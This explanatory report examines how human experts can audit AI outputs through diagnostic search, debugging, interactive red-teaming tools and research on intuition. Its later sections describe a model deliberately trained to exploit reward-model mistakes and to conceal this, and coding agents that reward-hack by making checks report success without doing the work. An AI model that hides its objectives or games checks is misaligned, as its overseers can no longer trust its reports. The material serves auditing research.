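Baltz and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with another search method, or with experts choosing settings in their usual way. The experiment shows that unexplained judgements can guide a search to a result nobody expected, but not that this is the best way to search. The experts also had instruments that measured temperature and energy, so they were very unlikely to believe wrongly that the plasma was hot. A physician choosing between letters has no such instruments, and a long search for the letter she prefers could end with one that only reads well, as happened with models trained on people's approval.

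The machine could run every eight minutes, but analysing each result left only two or three minutes to prepare the next settings. The team therefore prepared settings in advance for every possible sequence of up to nine choices. An editor could easily do the same, writing the next version of a letter for each of the two possible answers while the physician is still reading.

### Choosing the most informative question

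The random changes in the fusion experiment didn't use any theory of what might be wrong. If there is a list of possible causes, each with a probability, it is possible to calculate which question will narrow it down fastest. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of cause *i*. The result is in bits, and it is zero when one cause is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

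De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, applied this to electronic circuits. Their program needs a description of how the parts connect, how each should behave and how often each kind fails. It doesn't need a list of the ways a part can go wrong. The program repeats the following steps:

1. Find the sets of broken parts that would explain the measurements so far, and calculate how likely each set is.
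2. For each point that a technician could measure next, calculate the expected entropy afterwards.
3. Recommend the point with the lowest expected entropy.
4. Update the probabilities with the result, and stop when one explanation is likely enough.

The program looks only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation.

In their main example, three multipliers feed two adders. Adder 1 adds the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 adds those of multipliers 2 and 3. Every multiplier should produce 6, so both adders should produce 12, but adder 1 produces 10. The most likely explanations are that adder 1 is broken or that multiplier 1 is, at about 48% each. Multiplier 2 is unlikely to be the only broken part, because adder 2 would then be wrong as well. The best point to measure next is the output of multiplier 1, because it distinguishes between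 the two most likely explanations. The output is 6, as it should be, which raises the probability that adder 1 alone is broken to 94%.

But adder 1 works. In this example multiplier 2 and adder 2 are both broken, and their errors happen to cancel out at adder 2. The next measurement, at multiplier 2, reveals this. De Kleer and Williams suggest that a technician might stop measuring once a diagnosis reaches a probability of around 90%, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. Here, a technician who stopped at 90% would have replaced a working part.

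Siddiqi and Huang, who later worked on the same problem, describe this method as the state of the art and say it generally performs well. The technician only has to take a reading. In an audit, the physician's verdict would have to replace that reading.

When a row of components has a good signal going in and a bad one coming out, and all are equally likely to fail, the best place to measure is the middle. The same method could work well for long transcripts of AI agents. If a 1,000-step transcript ends badly, an auditor can look at step 500, judge whether the work has already gone wrong, and then look at the middle of whichever half contains the mistake. By repeating this, she would find the mistake in about ten checks. This only works if she can recognise trouble from the middle of a transcript, and if the work doesn't recover from one mistake and then go wrong again.

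### Eight possible causes

Suppose a letter troubles the physician, and her colleagues have thought of eight possible causes, such as a missing complication, a reassuring phrase or an odd order of events. If exactly one is the real cause and all eight are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

An editor can find the cause without her having to name it, by rewriting the letter to remove four of the eight suspected causes at once. If the new version no longer troubles her, the cause was one of those four; otherwise it is one of the other four. Either result gives one bit of information, and two more rewrites can narrow the remaining four causes to one. Removing one cause at a time would be slower, because the first rewrite would usually rule out only one of the eight and would gain about 0.54 bits on average.

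Now suppose that one in ten of her answers is wrong, at random. The most that a yes-or-no answer can convey is then

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

She needs 3 bits, and 3 divided by 0.53 is about 5.6, so she needs about six answers instead of three.

The editor could get six useful answers by numbering the causes from 1 to 8 and removing a different four in each version:

| Version | Causes removed |
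| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 6, 8 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 5, 8 |

Each cause would produce a different pattern of six answers. For instance, if cause 2 is the true one, only versions 1, 2 and 4 should satisfy her. Any two patterns differ in at least three answers, so even if she makes one mistake, the true cause still fits her answers best.

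The diagnosis would be right about 89% of the time with all six versions, and 73% of the time with only the first three. Showing her each of the first three versions three times and taking her majority answer for each would make it right 92% of the time, but would take nine readings. At three minutes each, six versions take 18 minutes.

The calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she is wrong about version 2 because she has misunderstood something about the patient, she will probably be wrong again when she rereads it, so repeating the question will make everyone more confident without making the answer more accurate. The cross-checks in versions 4 to 6 are a little safer because they change different combinations of things. The scheme also fails if there are two causes, since a version that removes only one of them may still trouble her.

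The selector can also use this measure to choose whole letters. The physician has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so her verdict provides about 0.48 bits of information on a letter that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. It provides only about 0.05 bits on a letter drawn at random from the pile, where 2% are faulty. To learn as much as possible from her time, the selector should favour letters whose status is highly uncertain.

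### Asking whether each step is right

Programmers have a method of locating a fault that needs no list of causes at all. Ehud Shapiro proposed it in 1982 under the name algorithmic debugging. Caballero, Riesco and Silva (2017), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, describe how it works:

1. A programmer notices that a program has produced a wrong result.
2. A tool called a debugger reruns the program and records it as a tree. The wrong result is at the top, below it are the intermediate results that went into it, and below each of those are the results that went into *them*.
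3. The debugger shows the programmer one intermediate result and asks whether it is what they expected.
4. If the result is right, the debugger discards it and everything below it. If it is wrong, the search continues in that part of the tree.
5. The search ends at a wrong result whose inputs were all right. The code that combined those inputs contains the fault.

If the programmer answers correctly, the search always finds such a step, because following wrong results downwards must eventually lead to one with no wrong inputs. The order of the questions affects only how quickly the search finds it. Shapiro's "divide and query" strategy picks a result that splits the remaining tree as evenly as possible. In the best case, about ten questions are enough for a tree of 1,000 results.

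The programmer has to know what each result should be but doesn't have to write down a general rule for it, so the method suits tacit expertise. It also works for faults like the one in Mrs Hale's letter, which is misleading as a whole even though every part is right. Suppose the AI system first extracts the events of her stay from the chart, then ranks them by importance, then writes the letter. The physician finds the collapse in blood pressure in the list of events, so the extraction was fine. In the ranking, she sees the collapse placed below Mrs Hale's appetite. The ranking is wrong but its input was right, so she can locate the fault in the ranking step without defining what a misleading letter is.

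This works only if the intermediate results were used to produce the letter, as they are in a system built in stages. If one model writes the whole letter at once, there may be no ranking to inspect, and the model's account of how it decided what to include could have been made up afterwards.

In 2017, after 35 years of research, Caballero and colleagues wrote that the technique had still not moved from universities to industry. One reason is that the trees for real programs can take up gigabytes. Another is that the questions can be hard to answer. Many debuggers therefore accept "I don't know" and return to the question only if they have to.

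Mistaken answers are a more serious problem for auditing. If the programmer wrongly approves a result, the debugger discards the part of the tree that contains the fault. Most debuggers in the survey had no way to take back an answer, so the programmer had to start again. One exception, Freja, accepted "maybe yes" and "maybe no" and could return to those questions if the search failed. An auditor who relies on a sense that something is wrong would need that option much more often than a programmer checking arithmetic.

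### When is another test worth doing?

In all of these methods, more information counts as better, but in medicine a test can cost money, cause pain or delay treatment. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a test is worth doing. A doctor who suspects a disease can treat it, leave it alone, or test first. Testing makes sense only when the disease is neither very unlikely nor very likely. If it is very unlikely, even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, and if it is very likely, even a negative result wouldn't rule it out, so the doctor should treat without testing.

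The two limits depend on the test's hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the benefit *B* of treating someone who has the disease, the harm *R* of treating someone who doesn't, and the cost *T* of the test itself:

- test rather than do nothing if the probability of disease is above (*fR* + *T*) / (*fR* + *hB*)
- treat without testing if it is above ((1 − *f*)*R* − *T*) / ((1 − *f*)*R* + (1 − *h*)*B*)

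Each limit is the probability at which the two options on either side of it have the same expected value.

For the physician, "treating" a suspect letter might mean phoning the family doctor to correct it, and the "test" would be reading the patient's full chart. Suppose that phoning about a misleading letter saves the equivalent of 120 minutes of later trouble, a needless call wastes 30 minutes, and the chart takes 12 minutes to read on top of the letter. With the chart, her hit rate is 95% and her false-alarm rate is 5%. (All of these figures are invented.) A faster test that is equally accurate widens the range in which testing is worthwhile:

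| Test | Let the letter pass if a fault is less likely than | Phone without testing if a fault is more likely than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full chart, 12 minutes | 12% | 48% |
| One-page timeline, 2 minutes | 3% | 77% |

A random letter has a 2% chance of being faulty, so neither test is worthwhile. A letter that the screen flagged has a 15% chance, so she should read the chart. If the letter also troubles her when she reads it, the chance rises to about 74%. She should then phone without reading the full chart, although a two-minute timeline would still be worth checking.

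The thresholds are calculated from estimates, so they are only as accurate as those estimates. Doctors diagnosing a disease can often base its probability on published figures. The physician checking the letters has only the strength of her unease, and would have to learn from seeded cases how often letters that trouble her that much are faulty.

### Diagnosing a patient step by step

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole diagnostic process, in which the diagnostician decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with a summary of two or three sentences. The diagnostician can then question a language model, the gatekeeper, which has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked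 for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers also estimate what the tests would have cost.

The Microsoft researchers compared physicians with language models and with their own system, in which one model plays five roles. The roles are to keep a ranked list of likely diseases, pick the tests that best distinguish them, look for evidence against the most likely disease, track costs, and check for errors.

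| Who diagnosed | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3, with simple instructions | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Five-role system using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several runs of the five-role system combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems did about as well or better on those 56.

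The test conditions explain more of the result. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to a specialist. They couldn't use search engines, reference works or AI tools, because the published answers were online. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case. The journal also picks difficult, instructive cases, so a low score is no surprise. None of the patients was healthy, so the test can't measure how often anyone would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Nori and colleagues acknowledge all of this and describe the comparison as a first approximation.

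The physicians also never saw a patient, which seems just as important for an audit that relies on tacit expertise. They received every finding as text, so a doctor who can tell from the doorway that someone is seriously ill had no chance to use that skill. The benchmark is good evidence that AI systems contain more information about rare diseases than a generalist can remember, but it doesn't measure what an expert notices without being able to say how.

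It does suggest that the choice of questions matters. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Given simple instructions, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The five-role system considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Across models from several companies, the five-role system raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, though part of that gain comes from the roles checking each other's reasoning rather than from better questions.

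The researchers also found that a selector can reveal the answer through the evidence it lacks. At first, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the diagnostician asked for a test that wasn't in the published case. The diagnostician could infer that the real doctors had never ordered the test, so it probably wouldn't help. The researchers changed the gatekeeper to invent a plausible result instead. When physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, they flagged only eight as possibly problematic and found none that leaked the diagnosis. An audit can't invent chart entries, but the same hint could arise if the selector has supporting material ready only for letters it rates as suspicious. It should prepare the same material for every letter.

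### How good are people's own questions?

If the physician directs the search herself, its success depends on what she thinks to ask. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, studied the questions people ask in a version of the game Battleship. Three ships, each two to four squares long, were hidden on a grid of 36 squares. Forty people recruited online saw 18 partly uncovered grids and could ask one question about each, in their own words, as long as it had a short answer. The ships had about 1.6 million possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the expected information gain of every question.

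People asked sensible questions but rarely the best ones. On all 18 grids, the most common level of quality was well below the best anyone achieved. More informative questions were only slightly more popular, with an average correlation of 0.16. People most often asked how long a particular ship was, in 185 of the 605 usable questions. They were still better off asking freely than just uncovering squares, because questions about a single square gave 0.75 bits of information on average, while all the others averaged 1.26.

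The researchers then asked 45 new participants to rank six of these questions for each grid. This time, people's rankings had an average correlation of 0.89 with the calculated values. In a third experiment, 41 people received the answer to their top choice and could earn money by using it well, and the correlation was 0.87. So people are much better at recognising good questions than at thinking of them. In a later paper, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis found that people also adapt their judgements of questions to a new goal.

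This resembles the auditor's situation, since she too can recognise something she can't produce on request. It suggests that the selector should offer the physician several next steps, such as the nursing notes or a similar letter, and let her choose. The suggestions have to be good, though, and GPT-4's didn't help people in the experiments by Recchia's team.

Asking for an example is often neglected but may be particularly useful in an audit. Some of the most informative questions in Battleship did this, such as asking for the location of any one purple square, but requests for examples made up only 8% of all questions. They are most valuable when what they ask for is rare. The physician could ask, "show me another letter like this one", but she may not think of it unless the selector offers that option.

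Battleship has clear rules and a computable best question, and an audit has neither, so a good question may be harder to recognise there.

### What an audit can borrow

Calculating the best question requires a list of possible causes, and an undefined fault doesn't come with one. The physician's colleagues can draw up a provisional list, perhaps from the contrasts that a repertory grid brings out, but it may not include the true cause. They can check for this first by removing all eight suspected causes from the letter at once. If she still objects, they have learned in three minutes that the list is incomplete. Other methods don't need a list of causes. Algorithmic debugging needs only the steps that produced the output, which the developer of a staged system can supply. The Optometrist Algorithm needs only something to vary, so it could improve the letters even if nobody learned what was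 wrong with them.

Stable answers are harder to guarantee. De Kleer and Williams assume that a measured value stays the same and that measuring it doesn't affect the circuit. Their method therefore excludes intermittent faults, but *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, by Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, describes a method for software that can handle them. An AI system may write a different letter each time it sees the same chart, and asking it about a letter may change what it says next. The auditor can avoid both problems by working on saved copies of the letters. Her own answers may still drift, because the share of troubling versions changes as the search narrows down the cause. Showing her an earlier version again would reveal some of this drift.

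The remaining requirement is that someone can judge each step. The physician can probably do this if she would recognise every step from her own work. Such steps include a rewritten letter, a list of events and a ranking of those events, but not computer code that sorts them or the numbers inside a model. Her judgement still needs checking with seeded cases, even for familiar steps, because someone who is good at judging whole letters may be much worse at judging a ranking she would never normally see.

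## What happens when people audit AI systems interactively?

So far the physician has mostly judged existing letters, but she could also test the system herself. She could invent a chart for a patient who nearly dies on the second night and then recovers quickly, see how the letter describes that night, and change the chart depending on the result. An auditor who works this way has to provoke faults as well as recognise them. If some form of help makes her report more faults, she may have provoked more of them, become better at spotting them, or started to flag sound outputs. Most existing studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

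### Suggestions for what to test

People who test a system often run out of ideas. AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro (one of the developers of LIME) and Scott Lundberg described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022), uses a language model to supply more. It works in a loop:

1. The auditor writes a few test inputs on one topic.
2. A language model proposes many similar ones.
3. The tool runs these on the audited system and lists the likeliest failures first.
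4. The auditor keeps the tests that reveal a real failure and discards the rest.
5. The kept tests become examples for the next round of proposals, so the search moves towards inputs that the system handles badly.

The auditor only has to recognise a failure, not define it. Ribeiro and Lundberg reported that AdaTest made people five to ten times as effective at finding failures as existing methods did. But each round of AdaTest builds on the tests the auditor kept, so she could end up with hundreds of variations on the first fault she noticed.

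Its successor, AdaTest++, gave people more control by letting them ask for particular kinds of test in their own words. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues had people use it to audit GPT-3 and a commercial sentiment classifier. The participants found failures on 26 topics, including some that earlier audits had rarely reported. Both studies were about finding failures rather than judging them more accurately.

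The systems in those studies are long out of date, but more recent work gives reason to worry about narrowing. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students spent 40 minutes looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The students could browse 50 worked examples from earlier expert audits. Each explained why the images might be harmful and encouraged students to think of similar harms to people they cared about.

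Students said the examples helped them get started and think about more than one kind of harm. Those who viewed more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (*r* = 0.77). But students who viewed many examples often submitted close variations on them. One looked at an example that contrasted professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then immediately reported a contrast between professional and unprofessional headshots. Varying an example slightly is an easy way to find something to report, so it could explain part of the correlation.

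The tool also showed which topics other students had neglected, and 12 of the 45 said this encouraged them to explore those topics. Even so, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. Every student had access to the examples, so the study can't show how much the examples broadened the audits.

The tool could also show the images from two prompts side by side, and about three quarters of the 164 reports involved comparing prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

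### Dividing the work between people and AI agents

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, compared audits with and without AI help. The audited system was a shopping assistant, which recommends products in conversation. The researchers based their division of labour on earlier work, including WeAudit, and on 15 consultations with three practitioners:

| Task | Who does it |
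| --- | --- |
| Choose a message to send to the assistant | The Scenario Generator suggests three, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Read the reply and decide what to do next | The auditor alone |
| Identify failures | The Detector, an AI auditor, flags them, and the human auditor confirms or dismisses each flag |
| Write the report | The Report Generator drafts it, and the auditor edits and submits it |
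| Group the findings of many audits | The Synthesizer alone |
| Decide which findings matter | Practitioners alone |

In February 2026, 71 students on a university course audited the assistant twice, once with the first three agents and once with no AI help. About half used the agents first. Each time, they had 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could. Most had never tried to make an AI system fail before, so they do not represent experts well. The tool mainly supported single messages at this stage, so students could adjust from one test to the next but had little chance to pursue a long conversation.

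| | Without AI help | With AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful messages, all students together | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Strategies that each student tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories that each student tried | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure that each student looked for | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Exchanges that students rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
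| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and the other 35 never succeeded with or without it.

Individual students explored a wider range of strategies and products with help, but the difference in types of failure was not significant after correction for multiple tests. As a group, the students covered every strategy and every type of failure even without help. The suggestions seem to have led more students to try the same strategies, since the median number of students who tried a given strategy rose from 10 to 21.5.

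The suggestions also steered the students. Thirty-three students sent only suggested messages, 21 sent only their own, and 17 did both. Twenty-four said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had, but six described becoming anchored to them. One of the six noticed that their own messages had begun to follow the AI's style.

Giving auditors the same suggestions is a particular concern when they rely on tacit expertise. A hospital might ask five physicians to test a system because each has learned to notice different things, and it would lose some of that variety if all five started from the same suggestions. Park and colleagues leave open whether repeated use makes auditors more alike. As a simple precaution, each physician could write her own tests first and see suggestions only when she runs out of ideas.

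### More failures, or more reports of failure?

A "success" in this study is an exchange after which the student concluded that the assistant had failed. Nobody checked these conclusions independently. A language model extracted each verdict from what the student had written. When students had AI help, much of that text came from the Report Generator, because they submitted 150 of 160 reports without editing the draft. One student said that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

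The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% may therefore be partly a change in the students' judgement. Suppose the assistant failed 4% of the time in both conditions and students noticed every failure. They would still report a failure rate of 14.2% with help if they wrongly flagged about 11% of the sound replies.

Messages that the students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when they had AI help, compared with 4.4% when they didn't. They may have learned from the suggestions, as some of them said, or they may have judged the replies more harshly because they could see the Detector's opinion.

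The Detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges. Students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of these and the same severity in 81%. But only 51 of the 310 exchanges counted as successes, so in at least 213 cases a student kept the Detector's label for the type of failure even though the extracted verdict was that the assistant had not failed. Agreement with the Detector's labels therefore does not reliably show what students believed, although it looks like the deference that Jain and colleagues found in single judgements. Students may have treated the label as a description of what they were testing for.

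Students disagreed about whether the Detector was useful. One said it repeatedly caught safety failures they would have missed, while another said it "wanted to over report".

Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to reason with, such as suggested tests, from help that does part of the reasoning for them, such as verdicts and drafts. The distinction is sensible, but students received all three kinds of help together, so the experiment can't show what each one did. It also can't show whether anyone judged replies more accurately. The paper suggests that future studies could have experts rejudge the exchanges without knowing which condition they came from. In this study, that would mean judging 558 short exchanges, or about nine hours' work at a minute each.

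Deng and colleagues checked WeAudit's reports by asking 84 online workers whether they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful. On average about 80% could, but this doesn't settle whether the reports were right, because someone can understand a complaint without agreeing with it. In a few cases, the researchers all understood a harm that most of the workers didn't. The researchers suspect this was because few of the workers belonged to the same group as the reporter. A majority vote could dismiss an expert's complaint in the same way. For example, people who have never worked on a ward might see nothing wrong with Mrs Hale's letter.

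### An audit with a known answer

Checking whether auditors are right is easier if someone has planted the fault. In 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* described a game based on this idea. One group of researchers secretly trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, programs that imitate human judgement to score a model's answers during training.

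The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. The model learned about all 52 from artificial documents, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited mistakes it had never practised exploiting, which suggests that it was pursuing high scores in general, and it also learned never to admit this.

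Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. They first explored it freely, then received one example of its odd behaviour. They had to explain the cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, but the teams' access to the model also varied, so the missing data may not fully explain the failure.

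Teams got many odd responses by talking to the model, but the breakthrough came from a very small part of the training data, the documents about reward models' mistakes. A team that found these documents could read the list of mistakes in them or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject.

The best team found the documents with 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and looked for features related to worrying behaviour by AI systems. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text on that subject worked equally well. But the autoencoder had an advantage when the only clue was a strange recipe. A search for similar text found more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward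 models' mistakes.

Unlike the studies of students, this game measured whether auditors reached the right diagnosis. It didn't measure how often they would see a hidden objective in a sound model, because the game didn't include one and the teams knew that something was wrong with the model they investigated. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that there may not be a small set of documents that explains a real problem.

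The result still matters for the selection of evidence, because the teams could tell from strange behaviour that something was wrong but needed a different kind of evidence to learn why. Similarly, the physician might notice that the letters play down frightening events but never discover why unless the developer also shows her the letters it used to train the system.

### What background does to an AI auditor

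*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how background material affects AI auditors. The study used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents a situation, simulates everything in it and tries to get another model to misbehave. Three other models then score the behaviour from 1 to 10.

The effects were clearest for reward hacking, here meaning that a coding agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work. Some AI auditors received the code of a real project as inspiration. Others received transcripts of the audited model attempting impossible coding tasks from a published benchmark, along with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The table gives average scores, each over about 20 audits.

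| AI auditor | Audited model | No background | Real code | Transcripts and abstract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The real code lowered the scores that had room to fall, and the transcripts raised all four. However, the abstract alone produced most of the rise, so the AI auditors apparently learned little from the transcripts themselves. The rise disappeared when the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking. Neither kind of background consistently affected the other two behaviours tested: carrying out harmful requests and endorsing bad code under pressure.

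No human audited anything in the experiment or judged the results, so it isn't evidence about people. An AI auditor in Petri also creates the situation that the audited model responds to, so background can change the model's behaviour as well as the auditor's approach. For instance, the real code made Grok's simulations more realistic, and the audited models may have cheated less because the task seemed genuine. Alternatively, the code may have made the AI auditor less inventive. By contrast, the letter that the physician reads beside a chart is already finished, so the chart can't change it.

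The abstract probably gave the AI auditors ideas about how to provoke cheating. It wouldn't help a person who already had those ideas, and might anchor others to them, as happened with some of Park's students. Separate models did the judging, so the scores also measure only how much misbehaviour the AI auditor provoked. They provide no evidence about whether background helps an auditor, human or AI, recognise a fault.

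### Acting on a finding

An auditor's findings are hard to act on if the auditor can't describe them. Before building WeAudit, Deng and colleagues watched 11 people test an image generator. All 11 struggled to explain which part of an image was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was off. One noticed that the poor people in a set of images all wore the same style of clothes, but didn't know how to say what was wrong with that.

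WeAudit's report form therefore asks what the images would look like without the problem. It asks this because a person's idea of a better image often makes their objection clearer, not to collect solutions. The physician could answer the same question about Mrs Hale's letter by rewriting a paragraph of it.

Park and colleagues showed their students' results to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at or with one e-commerce company. The practitioners wanted more than a list of failures before they would act. They asked for:

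- a record of what the auditors had tested and who they were;
- an account of how each finding came about, including why an AI agent had suggested a particular test;
- the exact sequence of messages, so that they could repeat the test after a fix;
- evidence that the AI agents doing the auditing were up to date and reliable.

They also had different priorities. One started with the most common type of failure and asked whether the model was at fault or a safeguard around it was missing. Another put severity before frequency, and a third would escalate privacy or fairness problems however rare they were. These findings come from a single company, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone fixed anything as a result.

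The request for evidence about the AI agents matters because the number of failures can change because of the audit itself. If failures fall after a fix, the shopping assistant may have improved, but someone may also have changed the Detector, or the Scenario Generator's suggestions may have become outdated. The experiment by Slater and colleagues suggests these effects can be large. With Grok 4.5 as both the AI auditor and the audited model, the average score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1 depending only on the background. Park's team recommends recording which parts of a finding an agent wrote, what the auditor changed, and the version of every model used.

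The physician's standard can also drift between audits. If the hospital reruns her invented charts after an update, she should judge the old and new letters in one shuffled pile, without knowing which version of the system wrote each.

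## When is an expert's tacit judgement unreliable?

The physician's unease about a letter feels the same to her whether or not the letter is faulty. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how far to trust such feelings in experts. Two of the main opponents were Gary Klein, who had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions were good, and Daniel Kahneman, who had studied intuitions that were wrong. They had expected to disagree about many things, but in their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition.

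### Firefighters and formulas

In the 1980s, Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. Most commanders considered only one action, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the action or tried his next idea. This works because years of experience have taught him to recognise many patterns. Chess masters, by one estimate, recognise 50,000 to 100,000. On this view, intuition is just recognition, and the neonatal nurses who sensed infections early were doing much the same as anyone who notices that a friend looks tired.

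The psychologist Paul Meehl started the opposing tradition in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only some of the information the clinicians had. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined the results of many more studies, 136 by Kahneman and Klein's count, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did better in 63 of the studies, clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

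Clinicians are less accurate than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, then tested both the clinician and the formula on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no information that the clinician didn't have, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

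This supports training an AI auditor on the physician's verdicts, since a model of her might outperform her. In a simpler version, she would rate each letter on the contrasts from a repertory grid, and a formula would combine her ratings. But a formula needs a complete enough list of variables and a reliable record of the right answers, and both are usually missing when nobody can define the fault. No formula could have used the nurses' cues, for example, until interviewers had helped the nurses describe them.

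The two traditions also set different standards for expertise. Researchers in Klein's tradition generally accept people as experts if their colleagues regard them as experts, while those in Meehl's compare them with the best available formula. A clinician can easily perform much better than a novice but still worse than the formula.

### Where intuition earns trust

Kahneman and Klein agree that an intuition is likely to be skilled if the environment is regular and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities. In a regular environment, some cues reliably go with some outcomes, even if nobody can name the cues. Learning them takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and caring for sick babies meet these conditions, but predicting share prices doesn't, because a price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Experts can still learn when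 outcomes are somewhat uncertain, as a good poker player learns which bets are worth making despite losing many hands.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One physician in the early twentieth century was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

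Expertise can also be narrow. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many professions. He found skill in livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff, and both in nurses, physicians and financial auditors. A financial auditor may be good at checking what customers owe but poor at noticing signs of fraud. A physician may be excellent at judging how ill a patient is but much worse at predicting how a family doctor will react to a letter.

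She can't tell from her confidence which of these she is good at. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he had come to know each one. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Confidence often depends on how coherent the information is rather than how good it is, and Mrs Hale's letter is perfectly coherent.

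These conditions are hard to check. Philip Tetlock needed about 15 years to establish that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein also don't say how regular an environment must be, or how quick the feedback. The conditions help show where to be suspicious, but a hospital that wants to know whether to trust this physician on these letters has to test her.

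### Judging text written by a machine

The physician got little feedback even when her colleagues wrote the letters, and AI systems could also make her environment less regular. A clear, well-organised letter from a colleague used to suggest that its author knew the patient, so she may have learned to relax when she reads one. An AI system can write every letter that way, whether or not it is misleading.

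A simple model suggests how much this could matter. Suppose her suspicion is the sum of two independent, equally informative cues, one from the letter's polish and one from everything else. Together they give her a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Now suppose every AI letter is exactly as polished as a typical sound letter by a colleague.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty letters flagged, out of 200 |
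| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters by colleagues | 80% | 5% | 160 |
| AI letters, if she judges as before | 29% | 1% | 57 |
| AI letters, if she ignores polish and becomes more suspicious | 55% | 5% | 109 |

If she changes nothing, the polish reassures her about every letter and she misses most of the faults. She also raises fewer false alarms, so the audit may seem to be going well. If she learns to ignore polish, she regains only about half of what she lost, because she now has one useful cue instead of two. To do better, she would have to learn new cues, which a new version of the system could also make useless.

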